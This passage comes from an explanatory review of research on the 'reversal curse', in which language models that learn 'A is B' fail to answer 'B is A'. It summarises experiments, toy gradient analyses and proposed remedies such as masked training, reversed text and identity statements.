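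GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results may not describe current models. Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro for the subjects of facts as well as the objects, but their figure for failed recall combines both directions.

### Evidence from other methods

Berglund and colleagues added their invented facts to already trained models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined what models learn in their original training. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an output would change if a given text were added to the training data. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. In larger models, this held even when the texts worded the fact very differently.

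As Berglund and colleagues summarize the results, texts in the opposite order had far less influence, and seemed to help only by making the answer's words more likely in general. Likewise, texts with English before Mandarin influenced translation into Mandarin much more than texts with Mandarin first. The study used influence functions on models of up to 52 billion weights, which depends on several approximations at that size.

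Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in 2023, in another part of *Physics of Language Models*, when they trained models from scratch on their invented biographies. Every biography began with the person's full name. The models almost always failed to name a person when given biographical details, although the training data included such questions about half of the people. Golovneva and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured 0.0% accuracy, even when the question listed all six details from the biography.

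A year before these studies, Meng and colleagues noted in the ROME paper that the method's edits are directional. In their example, a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. This fits the idea of a key-value memory, which provides no way to get from a stored property back to the name.

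But an edit can't show that ordinary training has the same limitation. ROME writes one value for one key, so its edits would work in one direction even if training normally stored facts in both. Training changes every weight in the model, and researchers could not tell from the mechanism alone whether some of those changes also help with the reverse question. Berglund and colleagues settled this by training models in the usual way and then asking them the reverse question. Their test doesn't show which weights hold the fact or how they store it.

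### Choosing the name from a list

A model that can't produce the right name may still recognize it. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, on the same invented celebrities. They then asked both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models:

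| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Name | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Description | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Name | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

After training on name-first facts, the models almost never produced the name when asked an open question, but they picked it from a list about 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After training on description-first facts, they could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when asked directly, but chose almost at random when the same question included four names to pick from.

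Lin and colleagues explain both results by the models' habit of starting from names. When they told four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70–100% of cases. Starting from names works well if the training text put the name first, because the model can recall a description for each name on the list and see which one matches. After description-first training, the model can't recall the descriptions from the names. One model wrote that the symphony's composer was Xavier Pendleton, a wrong name from the list, and chose him.

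Lin and colleagues take the success with name-first facts as a sign that models do understand that A and B are the same person. A more cautious reading is that the list turns a reverse question into several forward ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) ∝ P(B | A) · P(A)

so a model that knows how likely the description is for each name has what it needs to compare a few candidates. An open question supplies no candidates, and the model would have to go through every name it knows. The multiple-choice scores thus show that the weights hold usable information about the pair, but they don't show that the description can retrieve the name.

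### Weights that change in one direction

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Each training step changes the weights so that the model predicts the next word better. A step on "A is B" may add information about B to the representation of A, because that helps to predict B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but it would not improve that prediction. They did not test this explanation directly. The unchanged probabilities in their experiment are consistent with it, but they would be consistent with most other explanations too.

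A very small model shows the principle exactly. Let it consist of a single table Y, in which Y(t, s) is the score that input s gives to output t, and let softmax turn the scores into probabilities. Training on "A is B" reduces the loss L = −log P(B | A), whose derivatives are

∂L/∂Y(B, A) = P(B | A) − 1

∂L/∂Y(t, A) = P(t | A) for every other output t

A training step therefore raises Y(B, A) and lowers the other scores for input A. The reverse question depends on Y(A, B), which does not appear in the loss, so it stays the same no matter how long training lasts.

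Zhu and colleagues proved in 2024 that something similar happens in a simplified one-layer transformer, and called it weight asymmetry. If the relevant weights start at zero, the probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds chance, according to the summary in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

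The proof explains why learning a single fact in one order doesn't teach its reverse, but not why a large model fails to learn a general rule for reversing facts from the many it has seen in both orders. Such a rule would have to link different facts through shared weights, and the table above has no shared weights.

### The order in which a model predicts words

Another possible explanation is the training task. When A comes before B in the text, a left-to-right model is trained to predict B from A, but not A from B. If this is the cause, models that learn to fill gaps from the words on both sides should do better. Kitouni and colleagues argued in 2024 that the reversal curse stems from the choice of which tokens a model predicts. Jeon and colleagues report that the curse was weaker in their masked models in controlled tests.

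Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this by training the same models in two ways. They used GLM, a model that can learn either to predict the next word or to fill in a missing stretch of text, and trained it on the name-first facts of Berglund and colleagues:

| Model | Training task | Same order (%) | Reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
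| GLM-2B | Next word | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-2B | Filling gaps | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM-10B | Next word | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-10B | Filling gaps | 63.3 | 74.0 |

Both rows in each pair use the same model and the same facts, so the difference between them must come from the training task. This is the clearest experimental evidence about the cause.

Lv and colleagues also adapted the idea to Llama, which normally predicts only the next word. In half of the training steps, their method, BICO, lets every token attend in both directions, hides 15% of the tokens and has the model predict them. The other half are ordinary next-word prediction, and the finished model still writes from left to right. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from zero to 68.3% for Llama-7B and 71.7% for Llama-13B.

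The gains were much smaller on less artificial tasks. A model trained on ordinary arithmetic problems solved 6.5% of problems that required working backward from the answer, compared with 5.3% with next-word training. After training on Chinese-to-English translations, its accuracy from English to Chinese was 69%, compared with 63% with next-word training.

BICO also failed for description-first facts. When the question gave the name, BICO made the right description more probable, but rarely probable enough for the model to write it. Lv and colleagues suspect that models have learned that a person fits many descriptions but a description usually fits one person, so a name alone leaves the model with too many options. If so, the training task only partly explains the failure.

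### Names and the things they refer to

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether a left-to-right transformer can learn the general rule at all. They invented two groups of entities and six pairs of opposite relations, such as "wife of" and "husband of". They trained the model on both directions of every fact about the first group but only one direction of each fact about the second, then tested it on the second group. In this experiment, each entity was a single symbol with its own vector and had no name.

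Ordinary transformers learned the rule well. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the size of the model and the number of entities. They are slightly inflated because each comes from the point in training that gave the best test result. When Wang and Sun gave each entity a name made of two tokens, like a first and last name, accuracy fell to 0.0% in every version they tried.

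Left-to-right prediction alone therefore doesn't rule out reversal. Wang and Sun propose that reversal fails because of two problems in how transformers represent entities. One is inconsistency in where a model forms its representation of an entity. It does so in the lower layers when it reads the name, but in the upper layers when it is about to output the name. If the model doesn't connect the two representations, learning a fact with Mary Stone as the answer doesn't help it answer a question with Mary Stone as the subject.

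The other problem is entanglement. Two people with similar names activate some of the same MLP units, so learning about one also changes the representation of the other. Let α and β be the activations for entities a and b, and let g_a and g_b be the gradients of the loss with respect to their representations. If a training step with learning rate η changes the output weights that these units share, the representation of a changes by

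Δa = −η ‖α‖² g_a − η (α·β) g_b

The second term is interference from b. If the activations are α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² = 2 and α·β = 1, so b's gradient has half the weight of a's own gradient in the update to a's representation.

Wang and Sun tested these ideas by changing the model to remove each problem. They first had it predict the representation of the answer instead of the tokens of its name, using a design called JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture). This forces the two roles of an entity to share a representation. The model could then reverse many facts, but it did less well when it had more layers or when more entities shared a first or last name. In deeper models, the score fell close to zero when 20 entities shared each part of a name.

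They then reduced entanglement. Making the model wider helped a little, and replacing part of it with a memory layer, which activates only a few of its very many units, helped a lot. A standard transformer with the memory layer but without JEPA still failed, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic obstacle.

Removing the inconsistency improved the results, which is good evidence that inconsistency matters in this setting. It is less certain that it causes the reversal curse in large language models, whose training data and names are far more varied. The remedy also relies on information that a normal model lacks. Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network entity representations would form, and the memory layer works because every invented entity has exactly one name.

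They also showed that reversal is useful for reasoning in several steps. Suppose a model learns that X is 5, Y is 3, and X plus Y equals Z. It can work out that 8 equals Z, but to use Z in the next step it must reverse this and store that Z equals 8. Their modified model could make several such steps in a row during training, and it outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on large sets of these problems. The comparison favors the specialized model, because the other two were general-purpose systems that had to find the relevant statements among up to several thousand in the prompt.

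### Training on reversed text

If a model learns facts only in the order it sees them, it can also be trained on the reverse order. Golovneva and colleagues did this by training on each text twice, once as written and once mechanically reversed. Reversing the order of all the words turns "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to", which teaches the model names it will never need to write. They therefore tried two versions that keep some words together. One uses software to find names and keep them intact, and the other cuts the text into random pieces of up to 25 tokens and reverses only the order of the pieces.

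The table shows accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities for Llama 2 7B:

| Training | Name-first facts (%) | Description-first facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text only | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| With reversed text, names intact | 89.7 | 6.0 |
| With reversed text, random pieces | 99.0 | 70.0 |

Keeping names intact during reversal was enough for the model to answer reverse questions when the answer was a name, but not when it was a longer description, which the reversal had broken up. Length had the same effect in a test with invented code words, where a model trained on text with its word order fully reversed correctly answered 95.8% of reverse questions about two-word names but only 2.0% about five-word names.

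For the invented biographies, the two better methods raised the share of correct full names from 0.0% to about 99% when the question gave all six details, but accuracy stayed at zero when it gave only the birth date. In a reversed biography, the name comes near the end, so the model learns to predict it from all the details together and cannot predict it from just one.

Golovneva and colleagues also used reversed text in the original training of a model with 1.4 billion weights. Accuracy at naming a celebrity from the name of their parent, counting a success if any of ten answers was right, rose from 3.9% to 10.4%. Both figures are low because the model was small and had learned few of the parents' names. In tests of general ability, the model trained on text reversed in random pieces averaged 48.8%, compared with 49.4% for a model trained with the same amount of computation on twice as much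 normal text. The method therefore has little downside when new text is scarce, but otherwise training on more text is a slightly better use of the computation.

The procedure adds training text that states the fact in the missing order, "B is A". The model then does not need to infer this from "A is B", and the procedure does not teach it to do so.

### Masked diffusion models

Several studies have found that masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream are less affected by the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that they learn to predict in both directions, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this is incomplete. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the model to fill the blank in "____ is B". The reverse question puts the blank after B, as in "B is ____", and the model has not been trained on that.

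They fill the gap with an analysis of a one-layer model. There, the contribution of the word B to the score of A at the blank is

α · Y(A, B)

where α is the attention that the blank pays to B, and Y(A, B) is a weight that measures how strongly B suggests A. Most current models use position only to compute attention, so it affects α but not Y. Filling the blank in "____ is B" raises Y(A, B), and "B is ____" uses the same weight. The model can then answer the reverse question as long as the blank still attends to B when B is on its left.

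When one-layer models were trained on pairs of letters in one order only, the diffusion model answered 34–56% of reverse questions correctly, while a left-to-right model answered none. Jeon and colleagues also varied how the model represents position. With ten-token sequences, reverse accuracy was 43.1% with the method that LLaDA uses, 99.8% with one that keeps attention more similar on both sides, and 11.5% with one that mixes position into Y. The analysis predicts this order.

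When LLaDA itself was trained on parent-child pairs in one order, the probability of the right answer to reverse questions rose steadily but stayed lower than for forward questions. The analysis leaves out many of the full model's layers, so this result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it.

### Statements that seem to add nothing

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept left-to-right training and normal word order. They added statements to the training data that connect each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom.

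A small table shows why this could help. Let the columns stand for the inputs A and B and the rows for the outputs A and B, and let every association that the training data requires have the value 1. The value x, for getting from B to A, is free:

| | Forward fact only | With identity statements |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0, x | 1, x |
| Output B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the simplified transformer that Ma and colleagues analyze, training favors weights with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tends to be low when the rows are similar. For the forward fact alone, the norm is 1 if x, the entry for the reverse association, is 0 and 2 if x is 1, so training leaves the reverse association empty. With the identity statements added, the norm is about 2.24 if x = 0 and 2 if x = 1, so training favors filling in the reverse association even though no training example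 requires it. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-layer models with any number of pairs.

In a real language model, the plain identity statements did not work. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on 100 invented married couples, still answered no reverse questions. It learned to copy the name in the question instead, and answered that the wife of Bob is Bob about 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues then reworded the statements and trained the model on three kinds of sentences:

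- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

With these, it correctly named Bob's wife in about 50% of cases. Accuracy depended heavily on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. It was 55% at the best value and 12% at the lowest tried. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names, as one would expect from Wang and Sun's explanation. It was near 100% when the names were single-token numbers, but 10% when they were three tokens long.

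Ma and colleagues describe this as overcoming the reversal curse without reversed training data, which is true in that no training sentence goes from Bob to Alice. But "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains the model to give Alice as an answer about somebody's wife, and the other two sentences teach it that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name. The model still has to combine these pieces, which is more than recalling a reversed sentence, but the training data supply each step of the inference.

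### One stored fact or two

A model that answers in both directions might store a single fact that it can use in both, or store each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models after masked training to find out which. They call A the source and B the target in both directions. They trained the models on many facts in both orders, but on the test facts only from source to target.

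They compared two kinds of masked training. The first was BERT's standard method. The second, masked fine-tuning, works with left-to-right models. It puts a copy of the sentence with gaps in front of the complete sentence and trains the model to write the complete one. Normal next-word training scored close to zero on reverse questions, while both masked methods did better:

| Facts | BERT-type training (%) | Masked fine-tuning (%) | Either method, source never hidden (%) |
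|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

For the celebrities and the nonsense words, the first column comes from BERT-Large and the second from Gemma-3 4B, so the difference between the columns may be due to the models rather than the methods. BERT-Large succeeded, but Allen-Zhu and Li's BERT-type models failed at reverse questions about biographies. The two studies differ too much in their data and questions to show why.

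The last column shows what happened when Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated the training without ever hiding the source, A. The model still filled gaps, using context on both sides in BERT's case, but never had to predict A. Reverse accuracy fell to zero on all three datasets. To answer the reverse question, the model therefore needs practice producing the source from the rest of the sentence, and seeing the words on both sides is not enough.

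They also tried hiding each combination of parts with the abstract symbols. For masked fine-tuning, hiding the source at least some of the time was nearly enough. The BERT-type model succeeded reliably only when training hid both the source and the target. Ma and colleagues' results with identity statements suggest the same, since the plain version also had the model produce Alice's name but did not help it answer questions about Bob's wife.

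Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the MLP activations at the position of the answer for 20 facts. If both directions used one stored fact, the activations for "A > B" and its reverse should be more similar to each other than to those for unrelated facts. They measured similarity by the angle between activation vectors, and the angle between a fact and its reverse was large in both kinds of model.

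The activations for a forward fact and its reverse could be far apart and still have a fixed relationship, as if the model applied the same "reverse" operation to every fact. To check this, the researchers subtracted the reverse fact's activations from the forward fact's and trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between a fact and some other fact. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not tell a reversal from a comparison with an unrelated fact. For BERT-type training, it mainly confused reversals with comparisons between facts about the same source.

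They conclude that masked training gives a model two separate entries for a fact, one for each direction. They acknowledge that a more complicated reversing operation remains possible, because the classifier could detect only linear patterns. The distances alone are weak evidence about how the weights store the fact, because the activations at the answer position would differ somewhat however it was stored, since the model is about to produce B in one direction and A in the other. The experiment in which training never hid the source is stronger evidence, because a single entry that worked in both directions should have let the model answer at least some of the reverse questions.

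Jeon and colleagues' idea of shared storage is consistent with this. In their one-layer model, "____ is B" and "B is ____" share the weight Y(A, B), since both require the model to recall A given B. Recalling B given A uses a different weight, Y(B, A), which the model has to learn separately.
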